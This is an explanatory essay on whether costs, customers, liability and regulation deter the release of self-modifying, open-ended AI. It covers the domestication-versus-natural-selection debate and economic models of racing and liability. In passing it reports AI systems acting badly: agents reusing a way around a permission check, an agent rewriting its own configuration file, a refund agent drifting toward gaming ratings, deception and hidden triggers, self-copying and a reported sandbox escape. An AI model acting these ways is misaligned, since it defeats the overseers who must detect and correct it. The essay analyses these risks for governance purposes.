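# Do market and state incentives deter the release of open-ended, self-modifying AI?

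## What counts as a self-modifying system, and what would deter its release

A self-modifying AI system changes a lasting part of itself, such as its stored memory, instructions, program code or the numbers inside its neural network, and behaves differently afterwards. Parts of this idea now exist as working software, but the idea is much older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite helps.

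Writers disagree about whether anyone with money or power at stake would release a system that goes on changing its own code or goals. Some think costs, customers, courts and governments would all deter them. Others think these pressures are too weak, fall on the wrong people, or encourage release once companies are racing each other. They disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. A chatbot that remembers a customer's name and a program that rewrites its own objective both modify themselves, but there is little reason to expect the same incentives to apply to both.

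### What changes

A language model's responses depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. The scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary program code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a model that works in a loop inside a scaffold, taking actions and reading the results.

Under the criteria in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a change in an agent's behaviour counts as self-modification only if it grows out of the agent's own experience, it persists, and the agent does at least some of the exploring or learning on its own initiative. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why persistence matters. Two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses it and keeps nothing, so it has not modified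 itself. The other has, because it stores the method as a reusable skill and applies it in later jobs.

The lightest kind of self-modification changes an agent's memory or instructions but not the model's weights. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes A-MEM, which stores an agent's past interactions as notes and keeps revising the links between them, and GEPA, which rewrites a model's instructions based on how earlier runs went. A second kind edits the scaffold code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. A third kind changes the weights. In SEAL, a model writes its own training material, trains on it, and then takes a test, and the test score serves as the reward for writing better material next time.

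Changes to goals are harder to classify. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formally distinguishes between an agent modifying its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, and modifying its utility function, which ranks outcomes. In the first case, each action affects the world and also selects the policy for the next step, while the utility function stays the same. In the second, the action selects the next utility function, and the policy changes as a result. Present-day language-model agents have no separate utility function. What people call their goals is a mixture of written instructions, tendencies from training and remembered experience, so any of the other kinds of change can alter them.

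### How goals can move when nobody edits them

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses as its introductory example a company's customer-service agent that stores each past conversation along with the customer's rating. Conversations that ended in a refund got good ratings. When a new complaint comes in, the agent retrieves the well-rated cases and imitates them, and after a while it offers refunds to people who never asked for one. Its instruction to serve the company's customers has not changed, but in practice the agent now pursues good ratings at the company's expense.

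Summarising memory can have a similar effect. An agent with limited memory summarises its notes, then summarises the summaries. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how each rewriting can slightly overstate a user's mild preference, until the agent acts against what the user wanted. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes feedback through shared memory as implicit self-modification, because behaviour shifts even though no weights have changed.

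Conversely, an agent's behaviour could in principle stay the same after someone edits its goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) includes a test in which experimenters rewrite an agent's stated goal partway through a simulation and measure whether it switches to the new goal or carries on as its own earlier messages suggest. So locking the file that states an agent's goals does not fix the goals themselves. This makes a promise to sell only systems with fixed goals harder to keep than it sounds, and harder for a buyer to check.

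### Who accepts the change

Zhou and colleagues break self-modification into a loop of three steps. The current system, A(t), produces a candidate change (P). Some form of assessment attaches feedback to the candidate (F). A rule for retention then decides what to keep (R), which gives the next system:

A(t+1) = R( A(t), F(P(A(t))) )

The last step matters most for incentives, because whoever controls R can refuse. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sort the research into three groups by how much human involvement remains. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal, such as a set of programming tests, judges the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In the third, the system generates, judges and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey fall in the second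 group.

Crossing what changes with who accepts it gives the grid below. Each entry also notes where the system runs.

| What changes | A human accepts | A fixed test accepts | The system itself accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and instructions | An assistant drafts a standing instruction and its user approves it (imagined; release) | GEPA tests rewritten instructions before keeping them (research) | OpenClaw adds instructions to its own settings file (release) |
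| Scaffold code | Claude writes code for Anthropic and engineers review it (internal use) | The Darwin Gödel Machine tries out each rewrite of itself on coding tests (research) | The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes the agent and its evaluator together (research) |
| Weights | Claude helps Anthropic's staff to design the next Claude (internal use) | SEAL scores the retrained model on tasks (research) | Self-Rewarding Language Models grade their own answers and train on the grades (research) |
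| Goals | No example | An agent selected on task scores comes to rank scores above permissions (imagined) | The refund agent's memory shifts what it pursues (illustration) |

OpenClaw is a publicly available agent. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, relay a report that one copy scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and that people noticed the drift only two weeks later. The Claude entry for scaffold code fits only loosely, because *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, covers the company's whole codebase, which includes much more than Claude's own scaffold. An automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change. On the goals row, Chen and colleagues state that their scheme takes the objective as given, so their survey has no category for a system that asks its owner to approve a new goal.

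### Where the word "open-ended" fits

A process is open-ended when it keeps producing new and useful variants with no end point set in advance. The most cited formal version comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, all then at Google DeepMind. They imagine an observer who watches a system turn out one product after another and tries to predict what comes next. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

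- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the past always helps.

A television showing random static fails on novelty, because once the observer has learned what static looks like there is nothing more to learn. A television that jumps arbitrarily between unrelated channels fails on learnability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, meets both criteria, because as it trained against itself it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could then study. AlphaGo did this within a single game, so an open-ended system need not be general. It also need not produce novelty forever. Hughes and colleagues call AdA, an agent trained on a vast supply of simulated tasks, finitely open-ended because it stopped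 producing much novelty after about a month of training.

Chen and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which self-improvement is open-ended only if the system also changes the criteria or mechanism by which it improves, and no fixed outside standard remains. AlphaGo would not qualify, because the rules for winning at Go did not change.

On the strict reading, "open-ended" describes only the systems in the right-hand column of the grid whose own standard of "better" changes. These are the Red Queen Gödel Machine and, less completely, Self-Rewarding Language Models. The looser reading adds the Darwin Gödel Machine for as long as its tests can tell a better version from a worse one. It also adds the succession of Claude models, a cell where humans decide, because no company has announced a last version. Most of the memory row fits neither reading, because an assistant that learns its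 user's habits soon has little left to learn. The refund agent doesn't fit either, because it settles into one bad habit. Open-endedness and loss of human choice are therefore separate properties. New variants may keep appearing while people choose which ones to copy (the breeder scenario), or variants may copy themselves and survive or vanish without anyone choosing (the ecosystem scenario).

### Recursive self-improvement

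Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build better AI systems, then using those to build even better ones. It is "full" when no human takes part. Anthropic uses the term only for the full version, in which an AI system can design and develop its own successor autonomously, and says the field has not reached that point.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop of self-modification can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers. Picturing one program that rewrites itself is therefore misleading. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the "self" as purely structural, and its term "recursive auto-improvement" would work equally well.

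*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a usable test, which is whether the change a system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. An assistant that stores a customer's preferred date format has modified itself but does not meet this test. A model with frozen weights and no memory that writes the training code for its successor has not modified itself, yet it belongs to a recursive process if the successor does the same work better. Many self-modifying agents fall between these two cases, because they can rewrite much of their own code while the procedure that proposes and judges the rewrites stays fixed.

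### Release and internal use

Release means making a system available to people outside the company that built it, as a product, a service or downloadable files. Internal use means running it inside that company, including to build later systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment in nearly the same way and separates it from development, in which the tool is not yet used for any work.

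The word "deployment" is ambiguous on its own. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and deals with internal use separately (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Other laws count a company's own use as deployment, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). A system's status can also change over time. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company may use a system in-house first and sell it later, or keep it in-house for good.

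### Four reasons not to release, and four ways they could fail

The deterrence claim combines four claims about people's incentives, and each could be true while the others are false. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) addresses the separate question of whether an AI system would itself have reason to self-improve.

1. It costs too much. An open-ended search builds and tries many variants for each one worth keeping. The testing never finishes either: Sheth and colleagues stress that a system judged safe at one date may produce something above the acceptable level of risk at a later one, so an old certificate is worth less with every change.
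2. Buyers do not want it. A business that has built its own software around a model needs next month's answers to resemble this month's, and a product that keeps changing breaks things.
3. The law punishes it. A company that must pay for the damage its product does will think twice before selling one whose behaviour it cannot foresee.
4. States fear it. Governments may ban or restrict such systems because they could escape control, or because an enemy or a powerful company could use them.

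The claim about cost no longer holds if computing and automatic testing become cheap enough, or the improvements valuable enough, for the benefits to exceed the costs.

Competition that rewards speed can outweigh buyers' caution. A customer who prefers a stable product may still leave it for a much better one, and a developer who expects rivals to use self-improvement has a reason to use it first. Anthropic would welcome a slowdown but worries in the same document that slowing down might only let the least careful developers catch up.

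The threat of legal punishment deters a company to the extent that the company bears the cost of the harm it causes. It fails when that cost falls on others (an externality), such as strangers who never bought the product and cannot trace what hurt them. It also fails when a firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it could cause more harm than its assets could cover, because damages beyond the value of those assets do not deter it.

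The last way deterrence can fail is through internal use, which avoids pressures that act on release. States struggle to restrain systems they cannot see, and Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which systems a company runs in-house or what those systems can do. Internal systems also have no outside customers insisting on a stable version, and legal duties apply mainly once a system is released. Of the four deterrents, only cost applies in full, since the company still pays for its own computing. A company could therefore decline to sell a self-modifying system, use it to develop its next model, and then sell that model with its weights frozen.

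## The case that buyers, firms and regulators select for obedient AI

When an AI company sells one version of a model and drops the others, only some traits carry over into its next model. Customers have a similar effect when they choose one product over another. If these choices favour obedience, a system that rewrites itself unpredictably will have trouble finding a seller or a buyer, but if they favour whatever beats the competition, the deterrent to releasing such a system is much weaker. Since 2023, an AI safety researcher, two philosophers and three scientists have been arguing about which of these they favour, mostly in evolutionary terms.

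### Competition as natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Natural selection occurs in any population whose members differ from one another (variation), where some of the differences affect how many copies or offspring a member leaves (differential fitness), and where offspring resemble their parents (heredity). It doesn't require genes or life. According to Hendrycks, there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of those that do well.

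Hendrycks then argues that selection favours selfishness. A "selfish" AI in this debate is one that acts to keep itself running, or to spread, regardless of what its builders want, whether or not it feels anything. Natural selection tends to produce organisms that put their own survival and reproduction first. Cooperation evolves in narrower circumstances, chiefly when it helps relatives or when the other party can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances would hold for AI systems that are better than people at everything.

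In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich quote Hendrycks's argument that the pressure comes from competition. In his account, competing companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI and adopt the most effective agents they can get, and this can happen without anyone wanting a selfish machine. He expects those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules. Hendrycks also sees a trend in this direction over the past few decades, as developers moved from symbolic programs, which people could more or less follow, to deep learning systems whose abilities are nearly impossible to predict.

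Hendrycks pictures many AI agents acting in the world at once and likens the dangerous ones to an invasive species. An appendix to his paper contrasts this with an older picture of AI risk, in which the only AI that matters is in the top laboratory and the danger is that it escapes. If he is right, the market does nothing to deter the release of such systems and may well produce them.

### Who does the choosing

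Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions are a bare minimum and populations can meet them to very different degrees. They draw on the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. These include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and whether a small change in design brings only a small change in success (the smoothness of the fitness landscape). Paradigm cases of natural selection are at one end of this space. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they multiply but do not mutate.

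AI development differs greatly from the paradigm case of natural selection. Developers borrow from their rivals, so traits spread between product lines as well as from one generation to the next. New systems may come from wholesale redesigns rather than small variations. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what a change will do, which can shape both the variants they propose and the variants they keep. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of what to keep matters more. Even if the variants are random, whoever picks among them determines which traits persist. This choice is the retention step, R, in the self-modification loop described earlier.

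They compare this to domestication. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most choose their own mates. People bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and they killed aggressive individuals or kept them from breeding. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments, and differ in how many offspring they leave, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet this selection produced animals that are close to the opposite of selfish.

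Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. He shows that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, which covers dog breeding, and then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing. Hendrycks partly anticipated this objection in his appendix, which sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they argue that it greatly affects what kind of animal selection produces.

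AI was still domesticated by their test when they wrote, because people decided what to develop, approve and release, even when a system contained routines for improving itself. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some breeders wanted vicious dogs and got them, and an army that selects AI systems for lethality would control their reproduction completely. The domestication argument implies that AI will acquire the traits its selectors want, so it gives reason to expect obedience only where they want it and can recognise it.

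### Whether a ruthless market can favour docility

To judge whether buyers, firms and regulators want obedient AI, Boudry and Friederich look at two older industries, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because of regulation and better engineering. An airline that lets its standards slip can lose its reputation or go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, although early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

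In a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry sees the same pressure on AI. Companies, regulators and consumers all push for helpful, cooperative systems, to the point where the products become annoyingly cautious and sycophantic. Sycophancy fits this argument poorly, though, because a chatbot that flatters its users has adapted to what they reward and may leave them worse off. The customer-service agent described earlier went wrong in much the same way when it learned to hand out refunds because they earned good ratings.

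Boudry and Friederich concede that the older industries differ from AI in two respects. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on a short list of known failures, such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI could do harm in more ways than anyone can list in advance. Engineers also understand how reactors and aircraft work in more detail than they understand how a deep learning system produces its answers. They reply that neither difference gives selfish systems an advantage, because a wide range of uses brings a wide range of tests and rules, all made by people with some foresight, and opacity does not make selection blind.

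Even if that is so, a system can be dangerous without being selfish, and the two industries are weaker evidence that markets prevent danger. Both improved under strict regulation, so they are evidence of what a market and a regulator can do together, but little evidence of what a market does alone. Airline customers also bear the risk of a crash themselves. When an AI product harms outsiders instead of its buyers (an externality), the buyers' wish for safety protects the outsiders only by luck.

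### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026 by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper is the source of the terms "breeder scenario", in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem scenario", in which they do not.

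Boudry reports their examples of both breeding and ecosystems. Breeding includes genetic algorithms, a technique from the 1960s in which a programmer generates many candidate solutions to a problem, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. Developers now use similar cycles to improve prompts and whole models. The ecosystem examples include Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves inside a computer and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations without human oversight, such digital worlds have produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception. These worlds were open only in that nobody imposed a goal, and the programs never left their sandbox.

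Müller and colleagues do not claim, as Hendrycks does, that AI already evolves in this way, but they think current research is getting closer to it. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code. Boudry answers that this is breeding, because the machine's human designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions produce offspring.

The trio also argue that evolving AI could do harm long before it matched human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates its mammalian hosts without any intelligence. AI could also evolve faster than organisms, because it can pass on traits it acquires during use and improve by design instead of waiting for beneficial mutations. Boudry and Friederich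 had used much the same fact to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that change by design is less Darwinian and so less likely to produce selfishness. The two claims are compatible because directed change is both faster and less dependent on chance, and whether that is good or bad depends on who directs it.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry wrote that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He regards the trio's two scenarios as his own concepts of domestication and "going feral" under new names. He then condensed his criticisms into a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, and the trio's reply appeared in July 2026.

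### How far the comparison with breeding holds

The trio's objections mostly concern the breeder scenario, where Boudry feels safest. One objection is that AI has no single breeder. Once a developer puts a model's weights online, others can easily copy and change it, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". He replies that domestication has nearly always worked like this. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the separate decisions of thousands of people, many of whom had no plan. A variety of tastes also makes it less likely that all AI will end up with the same character, selfish or otherwise.

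Boudry is right that selection is not blind just because many people do the choosing. His reply deals less well with how easily models can be copied. A farmer can stop a bad dog from breeding, but a developer that regrets publishing a model cannot recall the copies. Everyone who has a copy then controls whether it is reproduced, and any one of them can let a copy run unsupervised.

Selection also continues after a product leaves the company that made it. The trio write that a firm may select for docility while a platform downstream selects for engagement, attackers select for offensive capability, and the market rewards whoever is first. They ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for higher THC content. Boudry thinks this is a play on words, like saying that poodle genes manipulate humans by making poodles fluffy. If someone breeds an AI for addictiveness or offensive capability,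 a human has chosen a trait that a human values, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible.

This seems correct as a point about evolution, but it concedes a lot about incentives. Cigarettes sold very well despite the harm they caused. If markets can reward companies for deliberately breeding harmful traits, it hardly matters to the people harmed whether the selection was blind.

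Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) raise a further objection in *Reply to Boudry*. Following Hendrycks, they argue that people will inevitably have to judge complex AI systems by "phenotype", meaning outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A company that tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it will cause about ten disasters a day.

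Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is probably true and "not without risk", but says that for millennia breeders picked the animals they liked without knowing any genetics. He and Friederich had already given an example of what can go wrong, a new potato variety that turned out to be poisonous because a dormant gene had switched back on. But a farmer who grows a poisonous potato can dig up the field and plant something else next year. The long record of breeding without understanding genetics is reassuring as long as mistakes leave the breeder in control, but it offers no comparable experience of a crop that escapes and actively resists recapture.

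The trio's main objection concerns intelligence. A diagram from their paper, reproduced by the HUN-REN Centre, contrasts AI development with farming. Farmers selected for traits such as fur colour or the size of a corn stalk, which did not affect whether people could control the organism's reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what has let humans control other species. Each round of successful breeding may therefore narrow the gap in ability on which the breeder's control depends.

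Boudry points to chess programs, which developers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now far outplay any grandmaster and are no harder to switch off. Yet in *The Selfish Machine?* he and Friederich describe a chess program as having a narrow goal and no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. They also report that developers are widely expected to have strong incentives to build systems that do have such a conception, because those systems will be more powerful. On this account, the market will move beyond the kind of AI Boudry uses as his example.

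The better reply is that dog breeders did select for docility, a trait linked to control. The HUN-REN announcement itself says that thousands of years of breeding made domesticated animals easier to control. AI companies could likewise select for ability and docility together. But the two can conflict, and Müller and colleagues argue that this trade-off between utility and controllability makes matters worse. An agent that asks permission before every step is easy to control but tiresome to use. Buyers notice the inconvenience every day but may not notice a loss of control until something goes wrong. How firms settle the trade-off depends on their incentives, so it cannot be inferred from biology or chess.

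### Deception

Selecting AI for obedience works only if people can detect disobedience. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an intelligent AI might work out how people are selecting it and hide its selfishness. They think this is close to circular, because the AI would already need to be somewhat selfish to have anything to hide. For evolution to be the cause, the selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. They do not rule out disasters caused by deceptive AI that arose in some other way.

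The trio replied that models can already deceive, and that hidden triggers, which set off unwanted behaviour on a particular cue, persist under ordinary safety regimes. Boudry points out that they gave no reference for this. He thinks the models are continuing a story. Because they learned from text by people, who deceive each other, they produce deception where a story calls for it, just as they declare undying love in a romance. When developers find such behaviour, they retrain the model to remove it. He cites the commentator Will Rinehart, who argues that competition to release new models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and that models' scores on alignment tests have improved over time.

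Boudry later argued more specifically that deception in biology serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. Even a moth with false markings on its wings has genes whose future depends on whether those markings deceive other animals. Once a language model is in use, it has no such stake, because its future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

This argument is persuasive for a model with frozen weights, but less so for a system that modifies itself. If misleading a customer earns the refund agent a good rating, the agent will imitate that conversation in later cases, which creates the kind of feedback loop Boudry says is missing. The loop acts on stored memories rather than whole agents, and it produces nothing close to a will to survive. But selection can resume after a self-modifying product is sold, when the company may no longer be monitoring it.

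Müller and colleagues answer that it matters little whether deception evolved or came from training. Either way, an AI that can deceive and also act has leverage over people, and could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate. They have a point where buyers or regulators are trying to select obedient systems, because deceptive behaviour spoils a test whatever caused it. Retraining removes the deception that testers catch and may leave the rest. Better scores on alignment tests are also only evidence of outward behaviour, so they cannot rule out problems that the tests miss.

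### If reproduction escapes control

Both sides agree that it would be dangerous for AI systems to reproduce on their own and compete for resources over many generations. Boudry and Friederich end their paper by agreeing with Hendrycks that, under those conditions, something like an animal's drive for dominance and self-preservation could be expected. Boudry also thinks it plausible that some AI is bound to go feral one day, through accident or malice.

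Evidence from animals and plants suggests that domestication only partly protects against a return to the wild. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of such returns, notes that domestication can leave organisms poorly equipped for life in the wild, but that many have survived there anyway.

How near AI is to that point is disputed. Müller and colleagues cite findings that AI systems can already copy themselves. They regard this ability as a possible route to the ecosystem scenario, but not yet as a product of evolution. Boudry holds that AI has been under "total" domestication for its whole history. A reader commenting on his later essay objected that OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That escape makes "total" look too strong, though it is not evolution, which also requires copies that vary and outlast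 others.

Once AI was loose, attempts to remove it could make it hardier. The trio compare this to antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Any imperfect control selects for the ability to get round it. Boudry accepts this and expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. In a footnote, he allows one exception, humans, who drove several species of large animal to extinction. He discounts it because those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AI would face competition from domesticated AI, though this assumes that the domesticated systems keep up.

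### Precaution, and what the argument supports

Müller and colleagues base their case for regulation on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

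Boudry objects that precaution also harms people. Opposition to nuclear power prolonged the burning of fossil fuels, which caused tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He concedes that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve a special rule, and mentions the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "anti-catastrophe principle". The trio also ask for more than the Rio wording supports. Its term "cost-effective" implies weighing costs against benefits, and a rule of always acting on the worst case leaves little room for that.

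In practice, the trio and Boudry favour similar policies. According to the HUN-REN Centre, the trio want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under "absolute and complete" centralised human control. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, which would be largely unnecessary if buyers and companies could be relied on to prevent such a release.

The domestication argument succeeds against Hendrycks's original inference. Competition between companies does not by itself breed selfish AI, because people still choose which systems to copy and can choose docile ones. The argument also gives good reason to expect that a product that openly defies its users will sell badly and that its maker will retrain or withdraw it.

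The argument gives much weaker grounds for expecting companies to keep self-modifying systems off the market. A breeder can keep an open-ended process running as long as it produces animals people want, and the argument gives no reason why breeding must stop once the animals are sold. A product that keeps changing after sale would be a problem for the company mainly because the company would no longer check each change before it took effect. Whether that deters a company depends on how much the changes improve the product, how often they go wrong, and who pays when they do.

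Boudry and Friederich point out a case between breeding and ecosystem, in which AI systems free of human control might direct their own evolution, using explicit criteria to choose which features to keep. They see no reason to think that this would be any more blind than human breeding. But foresight alone did not make dogs docile; breeders also had to want docile dogs. An AI that selects its successors might select for something else, or select very effectively for a badly chosen target. A company could hand that choice to an AI in-house, with no copy escaping and no customer involved, and the protection that domestication offers would be lost.

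### Telling a product from a lineage

If so much depends on who controls reproduction, regulators need some way to check. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, welcome the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but think it will be hard to govern by until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for five properties:

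- it can replicate or start new instances of itself;
- its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later versions;
- it has some means of variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning itself;
- something selects among the variants, whether a benchmark, user engagement, sales or success in evading controls;
- it can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser or cloud computing.

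The refund agent could have four of the five. It keeps memories, adds to them, favours those with high ratings and acts on customers' accounts. It cannot start new copies of itself, so for now it is a faulty product that leaves no descendants. Many ordinary business agents could also lack only the ability to replicate.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of where each version's prompts, memories and other components came from. They would allow release only under conditions such as no unsupervised self-deployment, no acquiring cloud computing without a human, and revocable authorisation. These are prohibitions and duties more than measurements. A company deciding whether to release an agent would need to know how much of the other four properties it may have before the developer must treat it as evolvable, but Rana and Singh do not specify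 this.

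## Economic models of racing, shared harm and liability

A single release decision shows how weakly the threat of damages can deter a company.

Suppose a firm gains B by releasing a system, and the system has a chance p of causing a disaster that does harm worth H. Suppose too that the courts work perfectly, so the firm pays for all the harm until its own assets, W, run out. A firm that cares only about money then releases the system if

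B > p × min(H, W)

Society loses on average if p × H exceeds the total benefit to everyone.

Invented figures can illustrate how far apart these two tests can be. Suppose B and the total benefit are both $10 billion, p is 1 per cent, H is $10 trillion and W is $100 billion. The firm expects to lose 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it releases the system. Society expects to lose $100 billion in return for a benefit of $10 billion.

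If a firm with $1 billion in assets causes $100 billion in harm, it is judgment-proof for the other $99 billion, because even a perfect court cannot make it pay more than it has. That $99 billion is an externality, so the firm will spend too little on precautions. A test that halved the chance of an otherwise certain disaster would be worth $50 billion to society but only $500 million to the firm.

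With these figures, the firm holds back only if the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent, but holding back is better for society whenever the chance is above 0.1 per cent. Self-modification could make the firm more cautious, because a system that keeps changing after sale has more chances to go wrong. If each change carried an independent 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, the cumulative chance would pass 10 per cent at the 106th change. A firm that expected hundreds of changes would do better to sell a version that could not change.

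### "Others will do it anyway"

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that even people who care about human survival may go ahead with a system they know to be dangerous. She imagines a developer deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet. The developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model threatens humanity, and values humanity's future less than ten times as much as their own career. To the developer, a 1 per cent chance of losing that future therefore matters less than a tenth of their career, while cancelling the project would do the career huge damage. Buyers can reason the same way. In one of Grace's examples, a client fears that AI systems are slowly disempowering humanity, but can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client hires the AI because a single purchase adds so little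 to the problem.

A developer has even less reason to hold back if it believes that others will go ahead anyway. If a rival is 90 per cent likely to cause the same disaster, holding back prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. When every developer believes this, even those who would have refused if the choice were theirs alone have a reason to go ahead.

The argument that "others will do it anyway" is weaker when the risks are independent. If two companies each release a system with an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk is 1.99 per cent, so the second release nearly doubles it. The argument is a good excuse only if the rival's release would cause much the same disaster, either because both systems share a flaw or because disaster is close to certain. It is also weaker for legal damages than for shared harm, because a firm that holds back while its rival causes a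 disaster may suffer along with everyone else but does not owe the victims anything.

### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry affects caution in a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

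A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

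s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if μ is at least e × n. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the formula gives a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 per cent. Halving enmity lowers the risk to 60 per cent for five teams and to zero for two.

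More information about capabilities can increase the risk. In the two-team case with full enmity, the risk rises from a half to two-thirds, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. When capabilities are public, a leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead if a rival is close behind, but can be careful if its lead is large.

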